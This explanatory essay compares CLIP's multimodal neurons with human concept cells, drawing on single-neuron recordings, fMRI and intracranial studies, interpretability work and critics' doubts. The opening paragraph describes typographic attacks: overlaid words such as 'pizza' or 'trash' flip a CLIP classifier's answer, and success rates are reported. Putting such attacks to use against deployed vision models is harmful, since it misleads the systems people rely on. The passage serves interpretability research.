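In one test, researchers overlaid the word "pizza" eight times on a photograph of a chihuahua. Before the change, the top answer from a classifier built on CLIP was "Chihuahua", at 17.5%. Afterward it was "pizza", at 83.7%. In a test on 1,000 photographs, adding the word "trash" changed the top answer to "waste container" 95.4% of the time while altering less than 8% of the pixels. Adding "meow" changed it to "Siamese cat" 46.5% of the time. CLIP learned by matching pictures to captions, and words in a picture often repeat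 the caption, so relying on those words was probably a useful shortcut in training.

Human cells respond to names too, but somewhat differently than to faces. In *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation* (2020), Rey, Gori and colleagues showed six patients three pictures of each person and the written name, and played a recording of the name, 30 times each. The cells responded later to names than to pictures. The researchers estimate that two pictures of the same person activate sets of cells that overlap by about 80%, while the sets for a picture and the written name overlap by about 40%. They argue that this lets the brain connect the name to the person while still registering whether someone saw a picture or read the name.

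CLIP also has some information about whether something is text, since some of its neurons respond to typographic features such as the ending "-ing". The typographic attacks show that the classifier gives written words too much weight.

Goh and colleagues compared these errors with the Stroop effect, in which people are slower and make more mistakes when they name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. CLIP made errors at a very high rate on such images, while people usually name the colour correctly. CLIP also cannot take longer over a hard image, as a person can. The Stroop comparison is about the behaviour of whole systems, so it does little to show whether single hippocampal cells resemble CLIP's neurons.

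### All-or-none or graded?

The 2020 recordings seemed to show a clear difference from CLIP. When two pictures of the same person both excited a unit, its responses differed significantly in strength in only 20% of pairs. In 28 of 35 units, a decoder could not identify which of the pictures the patient had seen from the number of spikes. Rey and colleagues called this a nearly binary code, in which a cell fires fully for its person and stays near baseline for almost everything else. They estimated that a cell has about a 4% chance of also responding to a closely associated person, such as Hillary Clinton for a Bill Clinton cell. When two associated pictures did both excite a unit, the responses differed in strength in only 14% of pairs. CLIP's Trump neuron, by contrast, fires more weakly for Pence than for Trump.

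*Single-neuron mechanisms of neural adaptation in the human temporal lobe* (2023) points out that this result may depend on the pictures. Researchers usually show a very mixed set for the best chance of finding a responsive cell. An actor, a tower and a spider are so far apart in meaning that a cell with a smooth tuning curve could appear to respond in an all-or-nothing way. With narrower categories, such as insects or clothes, the study found units that responded to several members with different strengths.

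In *Semantic Tuning of Single Neurons in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, Karkowski, Kehl and colleagues (2025) tested how concept cells respond to pictures related in meaning. They analysed spikes in real time and chose new pictures based on their similarity in meaning to pictures that had already excited a cell. Concept cells responded in a graded way, following semantic tuning curves that were steepest in the hippocampus. Across the population, continuous measures of meaning described the activity better than separate categories did.

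These findings make the human cells look more like CLIP's neurons. They also fit most of the 2020 results, because a cell can respond equally to every photograph of one person and still respond more weakly to related people. They are harder to reconcile with the similar strength of responses to associated people. But that comparison included only pictures that had passed the response threshold, so it would have missed the associated people who drew the weakest responses.

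Researchers also dispute whether "Halle Berry" cells are tuned to meaning at all. *A neuronal code for object representation and memory* (2025) reports that some of 3,173 neurons recorded in the amygdala and hippocampus respond to a region of a high-level visual feature space. That would make some "Halle Berry" cells more like ordinary neurons in a vision network, but it would not easily explain a response to a written name.

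### Timing, memory and context

In the 2005 study, the cells began responding about 300 milliseconds after the picture appeared. Mormann (2025), in *Single-neuron correlates of perception and memory in the human medial temporal lobe*, describes this kind of delay as "far longer than necessary for object recognition". The cells therefore probably do little to help the patient recognize Halle Berry, and may respond because the patient has already recognized her. The Spider-Man neuron helps CLIP match pictures to captions, so it contributes to recognition itself.

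Human concept cells also fire without a picture. Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, had 17 patients learn a short story built from pictures that had excited their neurons. Of 314 units that each responded to exactly one picture, 86 also responded to its written name, and the researchers counted these as concept cells. Those in the hippocampus and amygdala fired more, on average, as patients recalled the matching part of the story, before any picture appeared, but those in the nearby parahippocampal cortex showed no significant increase. Concept cells became active together again during deep sleep that night. The vision side of CLIP computes an output only when given an image, and it keeps no record of the previous one.

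A cell that stores whole events should respond differently to the same person in different stories. Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*. Nine patients learned two simple stories for each person or place, such as meeting Jackie Chan at the Iguazu waterfalls one Christmas. Of 33 units that responded to one of the people or places, 32 showed no significant difference between the two stories. The team could also analyse 22 of these units during recall, and none showed a significant difference. A decoder using all the recorded units identified the person or place 84% of the time but the story only 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

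CLIP's neurons are also stable, always giving the same output for the same picture, but only because CLIP's vision side receives nothing except the picture. A patient's hippocampus also receives the rest of the story, so its cells could respond differently to the same picture, which makes their stability an informative finding.

The brain also has neurons that respond to context. In *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026) asked 16 patients to compare pairs of pictures according to questions such as "Bigger?" or "Older?". Of 3,109 neurons, 597 varied with the picture and 200 with the question, but only 73 varied with both. One neuron responded to a biscuit whatever the question was. Fifty neurons responded to particular combinations of picture and question. The researchers suggest that remembering something in its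 context depends on the picture neurons and question neurons firing together. CLIP's vision side has no counterpart to the question neurons, because it receives no question.

Some researchers doubt that concept cells are the basic unit of these memories and propose that the hippocampus contains index neurons, each of which represents a whole episode. *On the origin of memory neurons in the human hippocampus* (2025) tries to reconcile the two accounts by proposing that index neurons become concept neurons as memories overlap. A cell first tied to one evening at the cinema might, after several films, respond to the actress who appeared in all of them. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, doubt the evidence for index neurons, partly because the experiments compared learning and recall only once. If index neurons do become concept neurons,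 a Halle Berry cell forms from one patient's overlapping memories, whereas CLIP's Spider-Man neuron formed because it helped match millions of pictures to captions.

### A closer counterpart in the temporal pole?

The temporal pole, at the front tip of the temporal lobe, may be a better place than the hippocampus to look for a counterpart to CLIP. It is widely regarded as a hub for semantic memory, a person's general knowledge of what things are. In *Concept cells in the temporal pole and the posterior cingulate cortex*, Dornier, Reddy and colleagues (2026) found cells there that respond selectively to one concept across different pictures and written names. These cells respond sooner than those in the hippocampus, which suggests that the temporal pole processes the information first and then passes it on. Their activity also reflected how similar concepts are in meaning, as measured by language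 models. In a later poster, Dornier and colleagues reported recordings from 1,146 neurons in 27 patients, including 239 neurons in the temporal pole.

On this evidence, the temporal pole is the better match for CLIP. Its cells seem to support general knowledge more than memories of particular events, and Goh and colleagues likened CLIP's neurons to the topic features of language models. But the evidence is still thin because it comes from a conference abstract and a poster. A stronger test would be to show patients the kinds of images that Goh and colleagues used for the Trump neuron, from Trump's close associates to unrelated people, and check whether the responses of temporal pole cells weaken in the same order.

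## How did researchers receive and test the comparisons?

Some press reports embraced the comparison with the brain. The Decoder's headline, *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, went further than Goh and colleagues, who had found similar responses, not the same kind of neuron. One forum reader found the CLIP neurons uncomfortably close to an understanding of abstract concepts. Four years later, Salon's *Humans think — AI, not so much* (2025) presented concept cells as something AI lacks, without mentioning CLIP.

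A few researchers tested the comparison, including Leila Reddy and Gabriel Kreiman, who co-wrote the 2005 study of the Halle Berry unit. Their co-author Rodrigo Quian Quiroga has continued to study the human cells and argues that no other animal codes memories in this way.

### Do networks trained on captions match the hippocampus better?

In *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus*, Choksi, VanRullen, Reddy and a colleague (2022) asked whether CLIP explains activity in the human hippocampus better than networks trained only on images or only on text. They used public data from functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood flow as an indirect sign of neural activity. Five healthy volunteers had each seen 50 ImageNet photographs 35 times.

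A scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, each containing many thousands of neurons, so the team could not look for individual concept cells. They compared patterns across voxels instead. For each pair of photographs, they calculated how much the two patterns differed:

d(i, j) = 1 − r(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the pattern for photograph i, and r is the correlation between the two patterns. Fifty photographs make 1,225 pairs. The team calculated the same differences from each network's activations and then correlated them with the brain's. A high correlation means photographs with similar activations in the network also produce similar patterns in the brain.

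Researchers tested four vision networks trained on images and text, including CLIP, and eight trained on images alone. All twelve had the same basic architecture. They also tested three language models, which received the words "a photo of" followed by each photograph's label.

The signal from the hippocampus was weak. Across all its voxels, one volunteer's differences did not match another's (the average correlation was −0.012), so the team used only the 30 voxels with the strongest responses, where the volunteers agreed better than chance. In those voxels, the multimodal networks matched the brain significantly better than either other group of networks. They also reached the noise ceiling, the level at which the volunteers matched one another, which no other group did in any region.

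This is evidence for multimodal training in general more than for CLIP. No comparison between two individual networks, such as CLIP and its image-only counterpart, was significant. Grouping the networks added measurements but not volunteers, and the ceiling was low, which made it easier to reach. Two of the multimodal networks had trained on far fewer pictures than CLIP, so the group's advantage probably doesn't come from the amount of data alone. The volunteers saw only photographs, so the experiment did not test whether the hippocampus responds alike to a person's face, a drawing of them and their name.

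Even a perfect match between patterns would not show that single cells match. Suppose that three neurons respond (1) or stay silent (0) to three subjects:

| Subject | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Halle Berry | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Spider-Man | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |
| Eiffel Tower | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |

Each neuron responds to one of three subjects in code A, like an idealized concept cell, and to two of the three in code B. In both codes, the correlation between the responses to any two subjects is −0.5, so every difference (1 minus the correlation) is 1.5 and the method can't distinguish the codes.

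The anatomy of the hippocampus makes fMRI even less suitable. Arruda and Quian Quiroga point out that neighbouring neurons in the medial temporal lobe usually respond to unrelated things, so the responses of concept cells disappear when a measurement pools many neurons.

Subramaniam and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing Vision-Language Integration in the Brain with Multimodal Networks*, used electrodes inside the brain, which measure neural activity much more directly. Seven epilepsy patients, aged 4 to 19, watched films while 1,090 electrodes recorded field potentials, the combined electrical activity of many cells. The team predicted each electrode's signal from the networks' activations for a film frame and a line of dialogue, then tested the predictions on parts of the films they had held back.

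The team's best-controlled comparison used two networks with the same architecture and the same training pictures. One learned from the pictures alone, and the other also learned to match them with captions, as CLIP does. The network trained with captions predicted the signal better at 218 electrodes around the start of words and at 73 around scene cuts, but only 28 electrodes were in both groups. When the team compared all the multimodal networks with all the others, the multimodal networks did better around both word starts and scene cuts at only 12 electrodes. The abstract's figure of 141 sites is an average over the more lenient tests.

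The multimodal networks were worse than the others at predicting the next word and classifying scenes, so their advantage doesn't simply reflect better language or vision. That advantage was small, about 0.05 in correlation around words and 0.03 around scene cuts at the 28 electrodes. The largest cluster of sites was around the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes, far from the hippocampus. The study supports the idea that parts of the cortex combine pictures and language, but it doesn't settle the comparison with Halle Berry cells.

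### Is selectivity enough?

Kreiman supervised Bocini's master's thesis, *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence* (2025), which examined ten CLIP neurons from the layer that Goh and colleagues had studied, including the Trump neuron. Bocini argued that selectivity alone is not enough evidence of what a neuron does, and scored each neuron from 0 to 1 on four properties.

Selectivity measures how well a neuron's activation separates pictures of its subject from other pictures. If the activations follow bell curves of equal width, it equals the ROC area from the 2005 study. For causal effect, Bocini switched the neuron off or doubled its activation, and measured how far CLIP's output moved. Robustness measures how little the activation changes when someone adds noise to an image, shuffles its parts or alters it slightly to mislead the network. For human recognition, 110 online participants named what they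 saw in images that strongly activated the neuron. Five of the ten neurons show the range of results:

| Neuron | Selectivity | Causal effect | Robustness | Human recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 1.000 | 0.216 | 0.377 | 0.871 |
| Trump | 1.000 | 0.279 | 0.239 | 0.613 |
| Arabic alphabet | 1.000 | 0.207 | 0.478 | 0.252 |
| Fashion model | 1.000 | 0.310 | 0.067 | 0.440 |
| Puppies | 1.000 | 0.198 | 0.040 | 0.204 |

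Bocini chose the ten neurons for their high selectivity, so the high values in the first column are expected. The neurons differ widely on the three properties in the other columns. A human cell with an ROC area of 0.99 might also rank anywhere on those properties, but researchers can't switch off a single cell in a patient's hippocampus to measure its effect.

The images that Bocini optimized to excite the Trump neuron activated it more than any photograph of Trump did, but no participant recognized him in them. Participants recognized him in about 65% of the altered photographs. Feature visualizations usually include constraints that keep the picture readable but often lower the activation, so they can make a neuron look more meaningful than its strongest responses would suggest. Optimizing images for a Halle Berry cell in the same way would be very hard, but such a cell might also respond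 to unrecognizable pictures.

Bocini also tested whether the first three scores together predict human recognition. The rank correlation was 0.33, but with only ten neurons, a correlation at least this strong would occur by chance about a third of the time (p = 0.347). Some low recognition scores may be due more to the participants than to the neurons. For example, English speakers might describe a picture of Arabic writing in words that don't match Bocini's label.

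Yossi Gandelsman, Alexei Efros and Jacob Steinhardt studied causal effects on a larger scale in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2025). They used transformer-based versions of CLIP, a different architecture from the one Goh and colleagues examined. They measured each neuron's second-order effect, its influence on the output through the later attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the image. Each neuron's effect was significant for under 2% of images.

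That is close to the 2.8% of pictures that excited the average responsive unit in 2005, but the resemblance means little because the first figure measures a neuron's influence on the output, the second measures a cell's firing, and the studies used different pictures. Gandelsman and his co-authors also found that a single neuron often represents unrelated things, such as ships and cars, so a neuron can matter for very few images and still have several meanings.

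### Quian Quiroga on humans, animals and machines

Quian Quiroga's 2026 review in the journal Neuron, *20 years of concept cells*, presents the cells as part of a uniquely human way of coding memory. According to Hospital del Mar's *The way we remember is the basis of human intelligence* (2026), he argues that other animals store a stimulus directly, whereas people give it a meaning and store that. In Ellipse's *Concept cells, the basis of our humanity*, he called the human-only claim "my hypothesis". He said there that different groups of a mouse's neurons respond when it meets the same companion in two places, but his patients' concept cells responded to the same person in the same way across different stories.

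Quanta Magazine's *Concept Cells Help Your Brain Abstract Information and Build Memories* describes the hypothesis that only humans have concept cells as hotly debated. No one has reported concept cells in animals in twenty years, which is some evidence for the hypothesis. But the cells may be harder to find in animals, because an experimenter has to guess which individuals matter to a monkey, while patients can say which people they know and care about.

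Rodrigo Quian Quiroga's remarks on machines are brief. In the University of Leicester's 2019 press release *Groundbreaking research identifies what makes human brains*, he suggested that concept cells could help explain cognitive differences with other species "and perhaps with artificial intelligence". In Brain Inspired's 2020 interview *BI 068 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga*, he asked what makes him different from HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Both remarks came before CLIP. Arruda and Quian Quiroga do not discuss CLIP in their 2026 review, and the hospital's summary of the Neuron article doesn't mention artificial networks, so neither shows what he thinks of the comparison.

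One of his ideas does apply to CLIP. In the interview, he suggested that language and concept cells evolved together, because a noun such as "horse" leaves out the details of any particular horse. CLIP learned from captions, and its neurons respond to a wider range of images of one subject than InceptionV1's person detector does, which fits the idea that language encourages abstraction. However, CLIP also trained on far more pictures, many of them containing text, which may explain the difference just as well.

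Arruda and Quian Quiroga also say that the human cells connect concepts differently. They argue that the neocortex organizes knowledge into categories, such as apples and bananas under fruit, while the hippocampus links things that occurred together in a person's experience. One neuron that responded to Jennifer Aniston also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the series *Friends*, but not to the rest of the cast. Another responded to Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren, who both appeared in *Rocky* films, but not to Sylvester Stallone, who played Rocky.

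CLIP's Trump neuron reflects associations that most people share. People can also form new associations within hours. After researchers paired two pictures, some human neurons that had responded to only one began to respond to both, whereas CLIP's weights stay fixed after training. Still, the actors are selected examples, and the graded tuning to meaning that Karkowski and colleagues measured suggests a more orderly arrangement.

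Arruda and Quian Quiroga reject the suggestion that many of these cells respond to visual features. They criticize a 2025 study of face-selective neurons by Cao and colleagues for showing each picture only once and for counting activity just two standard deviations above baseline as a response. They also consider the response time of the neurons that responded to a single person, 438 milliseconds, too slow for visual perception.

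### A feature found first in a network

Physiologists had recorded curve-tuned cells in V4 long before anyone studied curve detectors in InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues had said that finding a feature in artificial networks first and then in the brain would be especially strong evidence for shared features. High-low frequency detectors offered a chance to do this. Schubert, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues described these neurons in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021). They found the detectors in several image networks and suggested that these neurons help locate object edges, because a photograph often shows a sharp object against a blurred background.

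Ding, Tran and colleagues reported a related pattern in *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (2023). They recorded from neurons, trained a network to predict the responses, and used it to create, for each neuron, a set of very different images that should all excite it. Recordings in living mice confirmed that the images did so. The neurons needed a fixed pattern in one part of the receptive field, but in the other part they responded to a texture even when its light and dark elements shifted. In photographs that strongly excited the neurons, the border between the two parts tended to follow the edges of objects, where fine detail met coarser detail.

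The artificial and mouse neurons could both help find an object's edge from a change in texture. The match is only partial, because the artificial neuron is defined by the contrast between fine and coarse detail, while the mouse neuron combines a fixed pattern with a flexible one. Testing both on the same images would show how far their responses agree.

In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Olah cited high-low frequency detectors as a feature that researchers found first in artificial networks and then in rodents. He listed them with curve detectors and the Halle Berry cells as reasons to think that artificial and biological networks form the same features, and he described the CLIP neurons as very similar to the human cells. The order of discovery supports his argument, though calling the mouse result "the same feature" is generous.

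### Doubts about comparing single cells

The neuroscientist György Buzsáki called concept cells "a fantastic discovery" in Quanta Magazine, but he asked whether the single neuron or the population matters more. He also doubted that the hippocampus has enough neurons for a separate cell type for each proposed function, including places, times, borders and concepts. Elizabeth Buffalo, a neuroscientist at the University of Washington, suggested that one cell might act as a concept cell in one task and a place cell in another. If so, a label from one recording session would describe only part of what the cell does.

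The number of cells also affects how much each system depends on a single one. Quian Quiroga and his co-authors estimated that millions of cells code for each concept and that each cell may code for dozens of concepts, many of them related. The CLIP layer in Bocini's thesis has only 2,560 neurons. Switching off the Trump neuron or doubling its activation, the test behind its causal score, moved CLIP's output for pictures of Trump by about a third of its length on average. Losing one Halle Berry cell among millions would probably make almost no difference to the patient. This difference would remain even if the two neurons responded to exactly the same pictures.

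"Concept" is also a loose term. Cory Miller, a neuroscientist at the University of California, San Diego, noted that nobody can say whether people have concept cells for emotions. Quian Quiroga said on the Brain Inspired podcast that he expects large groups of neurons in the neocortex to represent abstract ideas such as happiness. OpenAI had included emotions among the categories that CLIP shares with the medial temporal lobe, but a cell can respond to smiling faces without representing happiness in general.

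The cognitive scientist Jay McClelland raised another criticism, telling Salon that brains probably use very different learning algorithms from current AI systems and need far less data. Salon mistakenly attributed deep learning to Hebbian plasticity, in which connections between cells that fire together grow stronger. Networks such as CLIP learn by backpropagation, which works out how each weight contributed to an error and adjusts it. This error doesn't affect McClelland's point, but systems that learn differently can still end up with neurons that respond alike.
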